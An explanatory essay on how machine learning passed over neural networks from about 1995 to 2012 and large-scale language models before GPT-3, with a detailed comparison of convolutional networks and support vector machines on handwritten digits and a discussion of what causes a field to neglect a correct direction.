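# How AI research passed over neural networks in the 1990s and scaling before GPT-3, and what that implies for alignment research

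## What it means for a field to miss a correct direction

A research direction is an approach that many separate projects can pursue, such as training neural networks or writing logical rules for a program to apply. Artificial intelligence (AI) research follows many directions at once, and people and money never spread evenly over them. Most AI researchers put little effort into neural networks from about 1995 to 2012, and into the large-scale training of language models before 2020, though both directions later came to dominate. Participants still disagree about how much those choices set the field back. People also cite both episodes in arguments over AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, because defenders of an unpopular alignment programme can answer that neural networks were once unpopular too.

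Here, a neglected direction is one that gets a small share of a field's people and money, whether or not it deserves more. Judging when a field was wrong to neglect a direction requires some knowledge of what its researchers were trying to build.

### Neural networks, training and language models

A neural network is a model made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. In a network for reading handwritten digits, the first layer receives the brightness of every pixel and the last layer outputs a probability for each of the ten digits. Training sets the weights, starting from random values and adjusting them on examples with known answers.

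Adjusting the weights requires a measure of how wrong the output is, called the loss. For classification, the usual loss is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct answer. A p of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.15 bits, and a p of 0.01 gives 6.6 bits. For each weight w, gradient descent computes how the loss L would change if w changed slightly, then moves w a small step in the direction that lowers L: w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w, where η is a small number that scales the step.

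In a network with several layers, that derivative is hard to compute for a weight in the middle, because the weight affects the output through every layer after it. Backpropagation solves this by starting at the last layer and working backwards with the chain rule. For example, a toy network has two weights in a row and no nonlinear function. The input is 1, the weights are w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 2, and the target output is 2. The first unit outputs 0.5, the second outputs 1, and the squared error is 1. The derivative for w₂ is 2 × (1 − 2) × 0.5 = −1. The derivative for w₁ is 2 × (1 − 2) × 2 × 1 = −4, which reuses the factor 2 × (1 − 2) from the derivative for w₂. A step of size 0.05 changes the weights to 0.7 and 2.05, and the error falls to about 0.32. The same procedure, repeated over many examples, can train networks with millions of weights. In *Deep learning*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015)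 credit backpropagation with letting such networks discover intricate structure in large datasets.

A low loss on the training examples proves little, since a network can memorise them. Researchers therefore hold back a test set and report the test error, which is the error on examples not used in training. A model that does well on the training set but badly on the test set has overfitted. *Dive into Deep Learning* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2021) gives the analogy of a student who memorises the practice questions and then fails the exam. A testbed is any setting in which people can try a method and measure whether it succeeded. A benchmark is a testbed with a fixed dataset and score, used to compare rival methods.

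Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. For large models, the common unit is the petaflop/s-day, which is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations.

A language model assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Training it requires no human labels, because the text itself contains the right answers. According to the 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, random guessing gives a loss of 8 bits per character, knowing only how common each letter is reduces that to about 5, and people reach around 0.7. Much of the final improvement toward the human level comes from rare cases where predicting well requires knowledge of the world, such as the fact that ice cream in a freezer does not melt. Some researchers therefore thought that a model trained to predict text well enough might develop general abilities.

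### The two episodes

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the paper that made backpropagation popular, and by the mid-1990s banks were processing cheques with neural networks that Yann LeCun had developed at Bell Labs. But the networks did badly on larger and more complex images. Zhang and colleagues date the slump in neural-network research from around 1995 to 2005, when other methods took over, above all support vector machines (SVMs), which find the widest-margin boundary between classes in a fixed feature space. *Fathers of the Deep Learning Revolution Receive ACM A.M. Turing Award*, a computing association's award statement carried by DFKI, places LeCun, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in "a small group who remained committed" by the early 2000s. The field began turning back to neural networks in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered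 a network, later called AlexNet, in a contest on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 85 percent of images, 10 percentage points better than the SVM-based winner of 2011.

In the later episode, OpenAI, which had far fewer resources than Google, trained increasingly large language models on much the same design, with GPT-1 in 2018, GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in May 2020. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, 117 times as many as GPT-2. Training it took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, and *The Scaling Hypothesis* puts the cost at about $5 million. Many people had expected the gains from size to shrink by then, although scaling laws (fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data or training compute) suggested otherwise. The gains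 continued, and GPT-3 could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its input without further training. Google Brain and DeepMind had the hardware, budgets and people to build such a model but had not done so.

### Missed, premature and rightly neglected directions

A missed direction is one that a field neglected even though the evidence available at the time justified more investment. A premature direction also succeeds later, but nobody could have advanced it much sooner because something it needed did not exist. A field can also neglect a direction for good reason, when the evidence of the day favours other work and more money would achieve little. Eventual success or failure does not settle whether a direction deserved more support earlier, because outcomes also depend on luck.

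Charles Babbage's analytical engine is a fair example of a premature idea. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) recounts how Babbage designed a general programmable machine in 1837 but never built it, in part because he had trouble making parts precise enough. Suitable electronics arrived only around the Second World War. The paper quotes a line from a television comedy that being too early is the same as being wrong. That may be true for an investor, but it is not quite true for a field, since by Hooker's own account researchers rediscovered Babbage's concepts a century later, with no continuous path from his work to theirs. Keeping a premature idea alive costs little and can still be worth funding.

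Three tests separate these possibilities, and they apply to any case of neglect:

1. What evidence was available at the time, for and against, to the people making the choice?
2. What could one more researcher, or one more dollar, have achieved then?
3. How many years sooner would success have come?

The evidence test is mainly a guard against hindsight, and its result for neural networks depends on the year. The history *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) reports that SVMs and other non-neural methods dominated many practical applications in the decade around 2000. It also lists successes that anyone could have looked up at the time. In 2003, for example, a convolutional network (the type LeCun used to read cheques) set a record of 0.4 percent error on MNIST, the standard benchmark of handwritten digits. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton later wrote that mainstream researchers had "largely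 forsaken" convolutional networks until 2012. The *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* calls this misleading and cites a 2011 traffic-sign contest in which a committee of such networks did twice as well as humans and three times as well as the nearest rival system. A vision researcher therefore had much more evidence for neural networks in 2011 than in 2000, and a single verdict on 1995 to 2012 would hide that.

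ImageNet is an unusually concrete example of how the value of an extra researcher or dollar depends on timing. Fei-Fei Li, who led the project, first planned to hire Princeton undergraduates to choose and label the pictures, but she and her student Jia Deng calculated that this would take more than 18 years. Using Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, which was then only a couple of years old, cut the time to two years. The same labelling budget would have bought far less in 2000 than in 2007, even for someone convinced of the value of big datasets.

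The number of years lost is the hardest thing to establish, and Hooker warns that it is difficult to model whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. An upper limit is easier to set. Neglect can account for no more than the time between the arrival of the last thing the success needed and the success itself. AlexNet needed backpropagation (popular from 1986), convolutional networks (trained that way by 1989), a practical way to run them on graphics chips (Nvidia's CUDA platform of 2006) and ImageNet (2009). AlexNet appeared in 2012, so the limit is three years. But this treats the arrival dates as fixed, and neglect may itself have delayed some of them. If more people had believed in large datasets, someone might have finished a dataset like ImageNet by about 2007, two years after the labelling marketplace opened, which would raise the limit to about five years. It would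 be higher still if enthusiasts had also paid for suitable chips, but there is much less evidence for that guess.

### Candidate causes of neglect

In *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024) argue that neural networks took fifty years to become dominant because of both material shortages and mistakes. Their account and the others yield five candidate causes.

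The most obvious explanation for why the field passed over neural networks in the 1990s is a lack of compute. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a typical processor in 1990 performed 10 million operations a second and a graphics chip in 2010 performed a trillion, 100,000 times as many. Hooker adds that the kind of hardware also mattered. Ordinary processors handle instructions largely in sequence and lose time moving data to and from memory, so they are poorly suited to the large matrix multiplications in a neural network. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another group did the same with two cores and four graphics chips.

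A field can also miss a correct direction because it lacks data or testbeds. In the 1990s researchers considered MNIST, with its 60,000 digits, huge. On small datasets, SVMs and similar methods often performed best, trained faster and came with theoretical guarantees, so it was reasonable to prefer them. Without a demanding benchmark, researchers also couldn't find out that a method would do well on one.

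A field can also misread evidence by concluding too much from a real result. Researchers concluded from unstable training runs that networks with many layers were too hard to train at all. The early ImageNet results could be misread in a similar way. The SVM-based winners of 2010 and 2011 improved so little that Fei-Fei Li began to wonder whether the dataset was too hard for most algorithms, but nobody had yet entered a deep neural network.

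Theoretical objections can do more harm than bad experiments, because they make experiments seem unnecessary. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that shallow networks could not perform certain complex tasks, and Leech and colleagues hold that the proof led two generations of researchers to largely avoid neural networks, including deeper ones. They also say that people misapplied statistical learning theory and inferred that large networks must overfit. The field then stayed with small models, which could not show that the inference was wrong.

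The last causes are incentives and lack of conviction. A mentor told Fei-Fei Li in 2007 that the trick was "to grow with your field". Sutskever, who went from AlexNet to co-founding OpenAI, has said that once data and compute were in place, only the conviction that combining them would work was missing. His own conviction turned out to be right, but plenty of people have believed just as firmly in ideas that failed. Conviction explains a success only if there was good reason for it at the time.

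The causes are connected. Scarce compute kept networks small, small networks gave poor results, and poor results looked like confirmation of the theory. Hooker stresses that a breakthrough fails if any one of several conditions is missing, so removing a single cause might have changed nothing. Still, the causes need to be distinguished, because a direction was premature if the compute or data it needed did not exist at any plausible price, and missed if both were available but people misread a result, trusted a bad theorem or would not spend the money.

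### The efficient-market inference

The efficient-market inference, borrowed from finance, is that a direction nobody works on is probably not worth working on, since otherwise someone would have taken it up. In 1970 the economist Eugene Fama defined an efficient market as one in which prices fully reflect all available information (quoted in lecture slides by Franzoni, 2026). In such a market, nobody can expect to profit by trading on what everyone already knows. Researchers compete for discoveries roughly as traders compete for profits. So if an idea is fairly obvious and the tools for it have been around for years, but nobody is working on it, then probably someone tried it and it failed, or it is harder than it looks.

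A direction that a field neglects is probably not worth pursuing. Suppose, using invented figures, that one in ten candidate directions is good, and that a field passes over 90 percent of the bad ones and 20 percent of the good ones. About 2 percent of the directions it neglects are then good. Even if the field were much worse and passed over 60 percent of the good ones, that share would rise only to about 7 percent. A newcomer who finds a neglected direction should therefore usually suspect that there is a reason for the neglect, even in a field that makes serious mistakes.

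The comparison between research fields and markets is weakest on how errors get corrected. A trader who thinks a share is overpriced can bet against it and profit if the price falls. A researcher who thought SVMs were overrated in 2003 could only work on something else, perhaps for a decade, while reviewers and funders disagreed. Bai Li, a computational linguist who has defended the comparison, grants that it holds better for incremental research than for groundbreaking ideas. He thinks deep learning could probably have arrived sooner, since the tools existed but few people before 2010 expected neural networks to work.

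That concession explains why these two episodes are the usual counterexamples. The people who passed over the successful direction were experts with every reason to find it, the potential gains were enormous, and insiders publicly argued for it the whole time. The ideas were also old. *Deep Nets* (2018), a review of neural networks in computer vision, acknowledges that almost all the basic ideas behind many of today's successful networks date from the 1980s and 1990s. The second episode followed within a few years of the first, when neural networks had just succeeded in the same field.

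The two cases are not equally strong counterexamples to the efficient-market inference. A reader replying to the article in Understanding AI argued that the conventional wisdom about neural networks had been right, because AlexNet's components did not work until someone had all of them to combine. If so, neural networks were premature for most of the period, and the inference fails only for the last few years. That defence is much harder to make for language models, because richer laboratories already had the compute and the text was on the internet. It is still unclear how strong the evidence for scaling was before GPT-3. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, which argues firmly for scaling, identifies no one who predicted quantitatively that GPT-3's new abilities would appear at the size where they did.

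## Convolutional networks against support vector machines on handwritten digits

Some of the best evidence about neural networks in the 1990s comes from the small task of classifying single handwritten digits. Researchers at Bell Labs, AT&T's research laboratory, compared convolutional networks with SVMs on the same images. Because they had developed both methods, readers had less reason than usual to suspect that they had tested one against a weak version of the other.

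### One group, two methods

In the early 1990s, Larry Jackel's group at Bell Labs worked mainly on neural networks. Isabelle Guyon recalls in *Data Mining History* that "everybody was working on multi-layer Perceptrons", which are neural networks with several layers. Her husband, Bernhard Boser, was building special hardware for them. Vladimir Vapnik, who shared her office, was promoting a widest-margin algorithm he had invented in the 1960s.

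Boser decided to program Vapnik's algorithm in the three months before he and Guyon moved to Berkeley. The algorithm had some success with straight boundaries, and Vapnik then suggested adding products of the input values. Guyon proposed getting the same effect with what is now called the kernel trick, a shortcut from another 1960s method. Vapnik resisted at first because the method's inventors had belonged to a competing team at his institute in Russia. Boser tried it anyway, and in 1991 the group had the SVM.

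According to Léon Bottou's *Neuristique s.a*, people developed both convolutional networks and early SVMs with SN, a neural-network simulator that he and LeCun had written.

Competition inside the group also improved the networks. LeCun, Jackel and colleagues (1995) write in *Learning Algorithms for Classification* that an early convolutional network, LeNet-1, was the state of the art for quite a long time. Colleagues then beat it with the SVM and two other classifiers, which led to the larger LeNet-4 and LeNet-5. Vapnik was also one of the paper's eleven authors, and he and Jackel made a bet that same year about the future of neural networks.

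### How a convolutional network classifies a digit

An ordinary network connects every unit in its first layer to every pixel. With several hundred pixels and a hundred units, that takes tens of thousands of weights. The network also has no information about which pixels are neighbours. If one unit learns to detect a stroke in one corner, other units have to learn separately to detect the same stroke everywhere else.

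A convolutional network avoids this by using the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position. For example, a filter with the weights −1, 0 and 1 can slide along a row of pixels with the brightness values 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. At each position, the network multiplies each of the three pixels by the corresponding weight and adds up the results. The outputs are 0, 1, 1, 0, so the filter gives a high value where the row gets brighter. If the edge moves one pixel to the right, the high values move with it, and the network doesn't have to learn anything again.

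LeNet-5 applies the same idea in two dimensions. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998), in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, describe its layers in detail:

1. The input is an image of 32 × 32 pixels. The digit itself fills at most 20 × 20 of them, which leaves room for the filters to centre on the ends of strokes.
2. Six filters of 5 × 5 pixels slide over the image. Each one produces a feature map, a grid of 28 × 28 numbers that records how strongly one feature is present at each position. A filter has 25 weights and one added constant, so this layer has only 156 adjustable numbers, although it has 122,304 connections.
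3. A subsampling layer averages each 2 × 2 block of a map, multiplies the average by a learned coefficient and adds a constant. The maps shrink to 14 × 14. This throws away the exact position of each feature, which varies with the writer anyway. To recognise a 7, it is enough to know that there is a stroke end at the upper left, a corner at the upper right and another stroke end lower down.
4. Sixteen further filters combine several of the six maps to detect larger patterns, and a second subsampling layer reduces the results to 5 × 5.
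5. A layer of 120 units and a layer of 84 units combine everything that remains. Ten output units then compare the 84 values with a stored pattern for each digit, and the closest pattern gives the answer.

The network has about 345,000 connections but only 60,000 adjustable weights. Backpropagation trains the filters along with the later layers. The only change is that the program adds up a shared weight's derivatives from every position where it is used before updating it. Filters that detect edges or corners emerge during training, without anyone specifying them, because they lower the loss.

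### How a support vector machine classifies a digit

For an SVM, each image is a point x in a space with one dimension per pixel, and the task is to separate the points of one class (say, all the 3s) from all the others. A flat boundary is the set of points satisfying w · x + b = 0, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Each training example has a label y of +1 or −1. If a boundary separates the classes, one can scale w and b so that the examples nearest to it have y(w · x + b) = 1. The empty strip between the classes, called the margin, then has a width of 2/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. Making the margin as wide as possible therefore means making ‖w‖ as small as possible.

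Real digits include sloppy and mislabelled ones, so a perfect separation may not exist or may be a bad idea. Corinna Cortes and Vapnik therefore introduced the soft margin, which lets each example i fall short by some amount ξᵢ, at a price. In its standard form, the SVM

minimises ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ, subject to yᵢ(w · xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

A larger C penalizes violations more heavily and narrows the margin. The problem is convex, so any local minimum is also the global one, and the same data and settings will produce the same classifier. Neural networks lack this guarantee because the result can depend on the random starting weights, and this became one of the theoretical objections to them.

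A flat boundary in the space of raw pixel values does not separate digits well enough. In the 1995 comparison, a linear classifier (not an SVM) misclassified 8.4 percent of the test images. A curved boundary does better. One way to get one is to add products of pixel values as extra dimensions, then draw a flat boundary in the larger space. But a 400-pixel image has about 87 billion different products of five pixel values, far too many to compute.

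The kernel trick makes this practical. Training and using an SVM requires only dot products between pairs of examples, and for some feature spaces a short formula, the kernel K, gives the dot product without computing the features. For images of two pixels, one such space has the three features x₁², √2·x₁x₂ and x₂². The images x = (1, 2) and z = (3, 1) then have features (1, 2√2, 4) and (9, 3√2, 1), whose dot product is 9 + 12 + 4 = 25. The kernel K(x, z) = (x · z)² gives the same number directly, as (3 + 2)² = 25. Replacing the square with a fifth power covers all 87 billion products with about the same amount of computation.

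To classify a new image x, the SVM computes

f(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ K(sᵢ, x) + b

The sᵢ are the support vectors, the training examples that lie on the margin or violate it. Each has a positive weight αᵢ, and the other training examples have zero weight. The SVM compares the new digit with thousands of stored ones and takes a weighted vote. Since one SVM separates only two classes, recognizing digits takes ten, one for each digit, and the usual rule is to choose the digit with the highest f(x).

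The main difference between the methods is that a convolutional network learns its features from the data, while the choice of kernel fixes an SVM's features before training. Training an SVM only decides how much weight each stored example gets. Fixed features make the SVM's training problem convex, which guarantees that any local optimum is a global one, but they also prevent an SVM with an unsuitable kernel from learning better features.

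The standard SVM also ignores the layout of the image. LeCun and his co-authors pointed out in both papers that it would do just as well if someone scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way. They found its accuracy even more remarkable for this reason.

### The results on MNIST

The Bell Labs group went through several datasets before it had a usable one. The first had 1,200 digits written by 12 cooperative friends, and classifiers soon exceeded 99 percent accuracy on it. The next came from postcodes on real mail but had only 2,007 test images. Then the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran a contest in which the training digits came from census workers and the test digits from uncooperative high-school students. Many entrants got error rates below 1 percent on held-out digits from the census workers but did much worse on the students' digits. The Bell Labs group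 mixed digits from the two sources to make MNIST.

In the 1995 comparison on MNIST, LeNet-4 and the soft-margin SVM both misclassified 1.1 percent of the images. Both also had to reject 1.8 percent of the images as doubtful to get the error on the rest down to 0.5 percent, and this rejection rate matters more to a bank than the overall error rate.

But LeNet-4 had a harder version of the task. *MNIST handwritten digit database*, LeCun's list of results, shows that this SVM classified digits that a program had first straightened, while LeNet-4 received them with their slant. A fully connected network, which like the SVM has no built-in information about the layout of the image, had an error rate of 1.6 percent on straightened digits. So learned features alone did not beat the SVM's fixed ones here. The networks became competitive when their designers also built in the geometry of images.

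Both sides then improved by teaching their classifiers how digits vary. LeCun and colleagues added 540,000 randomly shifted, stretched and slanted copies to the 60,000 training images, and LeNet-5's error fell from 0.95 to 0.8 percent. They did better still by boosting LeNet-4, which means training three copies in turn: the first normally, the second on a mix in which half the images were ones the first had got wrong, and the third on images where the first two disagreed. Adding the three networks' outputs gave an error of 0.7 percent, the best result in both the 1995 and the 1998 paper.

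Distorting the whole training set would have made SVM training very slow. Only the support vectors affect the final boundary, so Burges and Schölkopf, in *Improving the Accuracy and Speed of Support Vector Machines*, trained an SVM, shifted its support vectors by one pixel in each of four directions and trained a new SVM on the result. This virtual SVM cut the error from 1.4 to 1.0 percent. They wrote that SVMs were "not in this league yet" compared with LeNet-5 and boosted LeNet-4, but added that a different kernel had since cut the error to 0.8 percent. In 1998 Schölkopf, Simard and colleagues, including Vapnik, wrote *Prior Knowledge in Support Vector Kernels*, in which they designed kernels with local receptive fields, a standard feature of convolutional networks.

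SVMs later took the lead for a time. In 2002, Dennis DeCoste and Bernhard Schölkopf used straightened digits and shifts of up to two pixels to reach an error rate of 0.56 percent on MNIST, the lowest reported at the time. A fairly simple convolutional network retook the lead in 2003 with a record 0.4 percent. Simard, Steinkraus and Platt described it in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*. Their main innovation was a new kind of distortion that moved every pixel in a random direction and smoothed the movements so that neighbouring pixels moved together, which imitates the wobble of a writer's hand. With only the older distortions, the same network had an error rate of 0.6 percent, about the same as the best SVM.

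| Classifier | Year | Added training examples | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-margin SVM | 1995 | none | 1.1% |
| LeNet-4 | 1995 | none | 1.1% |
| Boosted LeNet-4 | 1995 | distorted copies | 0.7% |
| SVM, fifth-power kernel | 1997 | none | 1.4% |
| Virtual SVM | 1997 | one-pixel shifts | 1.0% |
| Virtual SVM, different kernel | 1997 | virtual examples | 0.8% |
| LeNet-5 | 1998 | none | 0.95% |
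| LeNet-5 | 1998 | distorted copies | 0.8% |
| Virtual SVM (DeCoste and Schölkopf) | 2002 | two-pixel shifts | 0.56% |
| Convolutional network (Simard and colleagues) | 2003 | older distortions | 0.6% |
| Convolutional network (Simard and colleagues) | 2003 | wobble distortions | 0.4% |

### How much of the difference is noise

Most of the gaps in the table are less certain than they look because the test set has only 10,000 digits. If a classifier's true error rate is p and the test set has n images, the measured error rate has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.008 and n = 10,000, this is 0.0009, or 0.09 percentage points. LeCun and colleagues put the uncertainty at about 0.1 points.

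The result can fairly be called a tie between boosted LeNet-4, with an error rate of 0.7 percent, and the best virtual SVM of the time, with 0.8 percent. The gap is about ten digits, some 70 mistakes against 80. If the two classifiers failed on entirely different images, the standard error of the difference would be about √150, or 12 digits, which is larger than the gap. Classifiers tend to fail on the same badly written digits, which makes a comparison on shared images more precise, but these two would have to share at least 63 mistakes for the gap to reach two standard errors.

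Other gaps are less likely to be due to chance. Boosted LeNet-4 misclassified about 40 fewer digits than plain LeNet-4, a gap of three standard errors even if the two had no mistakes in common. The first virtual SVM also misclassified about 40 fewer digits than the original SVM, or roughly 2.6 standard errors. So there is good evidence that boosting and shifted examples helped, but much less evidence that one family of methods was better than the other. Even the 0.4 percent record of 2003 was about 16 digits ahead of the 2002 SVM, or 1.6 standard errors on the same cautious assumption. Any record on a widely used test set also involves some luck, because the lowest of many noisy error rates is usually a little below the method's true rate.

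LeCun and colleagues wrote in 1995 that they were uncomfortable with the statistical uncertainty in their results on the postcode digits, where error rates near 3 percent meant about 60 mistakes. MNIST had five times as many test images, but by then the best classifiers had improved so much that they made only 70 or 80 mistakes, so the relative uncertainty was almost as large as before. The researchers had assembled 60,000 test digits but used only 10,000. With all 60,000, a difference of 0.1 percentage points would have been about two standard errors.

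### Memory and speed

SVMs had a clearer disadvantage in memory use. The most direct way to train one is to compute the kernel for every pair of training examples and store the results in a table, the kernel matrix. For 60,000 examples, the matrix has 3.6 billion entries and takes about 29 GB at 8 bytes each. For 1.2 million examples, the size of the training set in the later ImageNet contest, it takes about 11.5 TB, which is 400 times as much memory for 20 times as many examples. A neural network's weights take the same space however many examples it trains on, and the training program can read the images one at a time.

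This is less of an obstacle than it seems, because one can train an SVM without storing the whole matrix. Sequential minimal optimisation, which John Platt developed in the late 1990s, adjusts two of the weights αᵢ at a time and computes kernel values only when it needs them. It reaches the same solution with far less memory, though the computing time still grows quickly with the number of examples. Low-rank approximations, such as the Nyström method, compare every example with only a small sample of the others. With a sample of 1,000, the matrix shrinks to about 0.5 GB for 60,000 examples and 10 GB for 1.2 million, with some loss of accuracy. One can also drop the kernel and train a linear SVM on hand-designed features. The ImageNet winners of 2010 and 2011 used SVMs, so memory did not keep the method off large datasets.

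In 1995, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5 also took longer to train than the soft-margin SVM. On a Sparc 10 workstation, LeNet-4 took 14 days and LeNet-5 took 20, while the SVM took 10.

The SVM's main handicap was that it was slow to use once trained, because it has to compare each new digit with all its support vectors. Burges and Schölkopf's ten original SVMs had 19,523 support vectors between them (counting repeats), and the virtual SVMs had 44,444. The original version needed about 14 million multiplications per digit, some 40 times as many as LeNet-5. In the 1995 timings, a Sparc 10 took 2 seconds to classify a digit with the SVM and 0.04 seconds with LeNet-5. A bank with a million cheques a day, and six digits to read on each, would need about 140 such workstations running around the clock for the SVM and 3 for LeNet-5.

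SVMs were also starting to need less computation. Burges and Schölkopf replaced the 44,444 support vectors with 890 artificial ones, chosen to keep the boundary nearly the same. The error rose only from 1.0 to 1.1 percent, and the computation fell to less than twice that of LeNet-5. But more than a decade later, the project page *Handwritten Digit Classification* (2009) still described SVMs on raw pixels as impractical because of the computation needed to run them, though it rated their accuracy as state of the art.

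### What a reader in 1998 could have inferred

On accuracy alone, a reader in 1998 had no good reason to prefer either method. They had some reason to expect more improvement from SVMs, whose error rate had fallen from 1.4 to 0.8 percent within a short time, while LeNet-4 and LeNet-5 came from a line of work that went back to 1989. SVMs also did well without any built-in knowledge of images, so they were the sensible thing to try first for someone with a new problem, a few thousand examples and no idea what structure to build into a network.

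For image tasks with plenty of data, the evidence leaned towards the networks. LeNet-5's accuracy improved as its training set grew from 15,000 to 30,000 to 60,000 images, and had not levelled off. LeCun and his co-authors predicted in 1995, and again in 1998, that the advantage of neural networks would become "more striking" as datasets grew. This was a good prediction, but their published curve covers only LeNet-5, and without a matching curve for the SVM a reader could not tell which method would gain more accuracy from extra data. Their argument was stronger on speed and memory, where the networks already had measured advantages.

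MNIST could not settle the matter because it left hardly any room for improvement. The group estimated that people misread 0.2 percent of its digits. Boosted LeNet-4 misread only about 50 more digits than people would, so even a much better method could have shown only a small gain.

The strongest evidence for neural networks came from commercial use rather than the benchmark. NCR, a maker of banking machines, sold a cheque reader built around LeNet-5. Its volume by 1998 is unclear, since the abstract of that year's paper gives several million cheques a day and the introduction gives millions a month. Bottou estimates that the system processed about 10 percent of all cheques written in the United States over more than ten years. The 1998 paper also reports that a large proportion of commercial character-reading systems used multilayer networks trained with backpropagation.

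Reading cheques requires abilities that MNIST does not test. MNIST digits are already cut out and centred, but software reading a cheque must first find the digits, and it often cuts them in the wrong place or leaves stray marks. LeNet-5 could still read digits between about half and twice the normal size, or tilted by up to 30 degrees. The group could also train a network together with the rest of the cheque-reading system, so that it learned to reject badly cut pieces as well as recognise digits. Anyone who knew this could not reasonably believe that neural networks were too unreliable for practical work.

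Cheques were still an easy case in other ways. They have only ten kinds of digit, the images are small, examples are plentiful, and a bank can pass any doubtful cheque to a clerk. Success on cheques was weak evidence that a network could recognise thousands of kinds of object in larger, more complex images, where networks had so far done badly. So in 1998 it was reasonable to bet on SVMs for many problems and to doubt that convolutional networks would soon work on photographs. But the digit results did not justify giving up on convolutional networks, because they had at least tied with the best alternative, ran faster and were already in commercial use.

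## Why machine learning researchers turned away from neural networks after 1995

Despite the digit results and the cheque readers, machine learning researchers were abandoning neural networks by the late 1990s. In 2000 the organisers of NIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems, now called NeurIPS), one of the field's main conferences, pointed out that having "neural networks" in a submission's title correlated negatively with acceptance, while SVMs, Bayesian networks and variational methods correlated positively. Simard and colleagues cited this at the start of their 2003 paper, which reported a record digit result.

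This remark is weak evidence of prejudice. Simard and colleagues give no figures, so the correlation may have been small. Reviewers may have marked down papers on neural networks, or the strongest researchers may already have moved to other methods. Either way, a student choosing a thesis topic in 2000 had a good reason to choose a topic other than neural networks.

### How far the retreat went

In *Neurons Spike Back*, Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) used citations to compare the standing of neural networks with that of symbolic AI, in which programmers write knowledge down as rules and symbols. They searched Web of Science, a database of scientific publications. Terms such as "artificial neural network", "perceptron" and "backprop" returned 106,278 publications, and terms from symbolic AI returned 65,522. They then counted how many publications from each set other papers cited over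 time, adjusted for the size of the database, and took the ratio of the two counts. By this measure, symbolic AI gradually took the lead from the early 1960s, and neural networks regained it in the mid-1990s.

So by this measure neural networks became dominant at about the time researchers were supposedly giving up on them. This is mainly because it compares networks with symbolic AI, not with SVMs, so it can't detect a move from networks to SVMs. In the article's map of the most cited AI authors, Vapnik appears in the same cluster as LeCun and Hinton. The ratio can also rise because interest in expert systems collapsed, even if work on networks doesn't increase. And it counts an engineer who fits a small network to factory data the same as a researcher trying to improve the method.

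The citations rule out a general collapse. Journals such as *Neural Computation* and *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks* kept publishing throughout. In his lecture *The ups and downs of back propagation*, Hinton recalls that psychologists still widely used backpropagation for their models and companies used it for practical jobs such as detecting credit card fraud. But most serious researchers in machine learning had given up on it by the late 1990s.

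People who were there describe a steep decline of neural networks within that community. Cardon and colleagues interviewed three French computer scientists who took part in the later revival. One said that only five laboratories in the world knew how to train the networks, and that when LeCun visited as a guest professor, nobody wanted to have lunch with him. Mitchell (2026), in *The History of Machine Learning with Tom Mitchell*, recalls that neural networks were "very scarce" in machine learning by 2012, and that AlexNet was the only one in that year's ImageNet contest. These recollections date from after neural networks had succeeded and may be exaggerated, but they agree with each other and with the NIPS remark. The retreat was severe among the few thousand people who developed learning methods, but there was little sign of it among the much larger number who used them.

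### Local minima, tuning and repeatability

The most common objection was that a neural network's loss, unlike an SVM's, is not convex. A convex function's value halfway between two points is never higher than the average of its values at those points, which is why it has no bad local minima. One of the interviewed researchers remembers submitting papers for years and getting the same reply, that the networks weren't convex.

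Even a network with just two weights in a row, w₁ and w₂, shows the problem. Its output for an input of 1 is w₁w₂, so if the target is 1, the loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)². The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give a loss of 0, but halfway between them, at (0, 0), the loss is 1, so the loss isn't convex.

But this network has no bad local minimum. The slope is zero only where w₁w₂ = 1, which is a perfect solution, and at (0, 0), where the loss still falls if both weights grow together. With small enough steps, gradient descent finds a perfect solution from almost any starting point. So non-convexity removes the guarantee of finding the best solution, but training can still succeed. Larger networks can have bad local minima, and it takes experiments to find out whether training gets stuck in them.

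Convolutional networks trained well in the 1990s, but other networks with several hidden layers did badly on everything except toy problems, as Hinton acknowledges in the lecture. People who had tried them therefore had real failures to explain, and local minima were a natural explanation. Badly scaled starting weights, which made the gradients vanish, were a larger cause. In *Who is Afraid of Non-Convex Loss Functions?* (2007), LeCun accused the NIPS community of a "convexivitis epidemic" that kept applications from moving beyond SVMs and a few other simple models.

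The complaint that networks were hard to tune was better founded. A user had to choose the number of layers and units, the step size, the starting weights and when to stop, and a bad choice could ruin the result. Programming errors were also hard to notice. Simard and colleagues warn that a network with a bug sometimes still gives reasonable results, because the learning partly compensates for it. A user could easily blame the method for mediocre results that a bug had caused. Simard and colleagues recommend testing each part of the program by changing its inputs and weights slightly and checking that the computed derivatives match the changes in the output.

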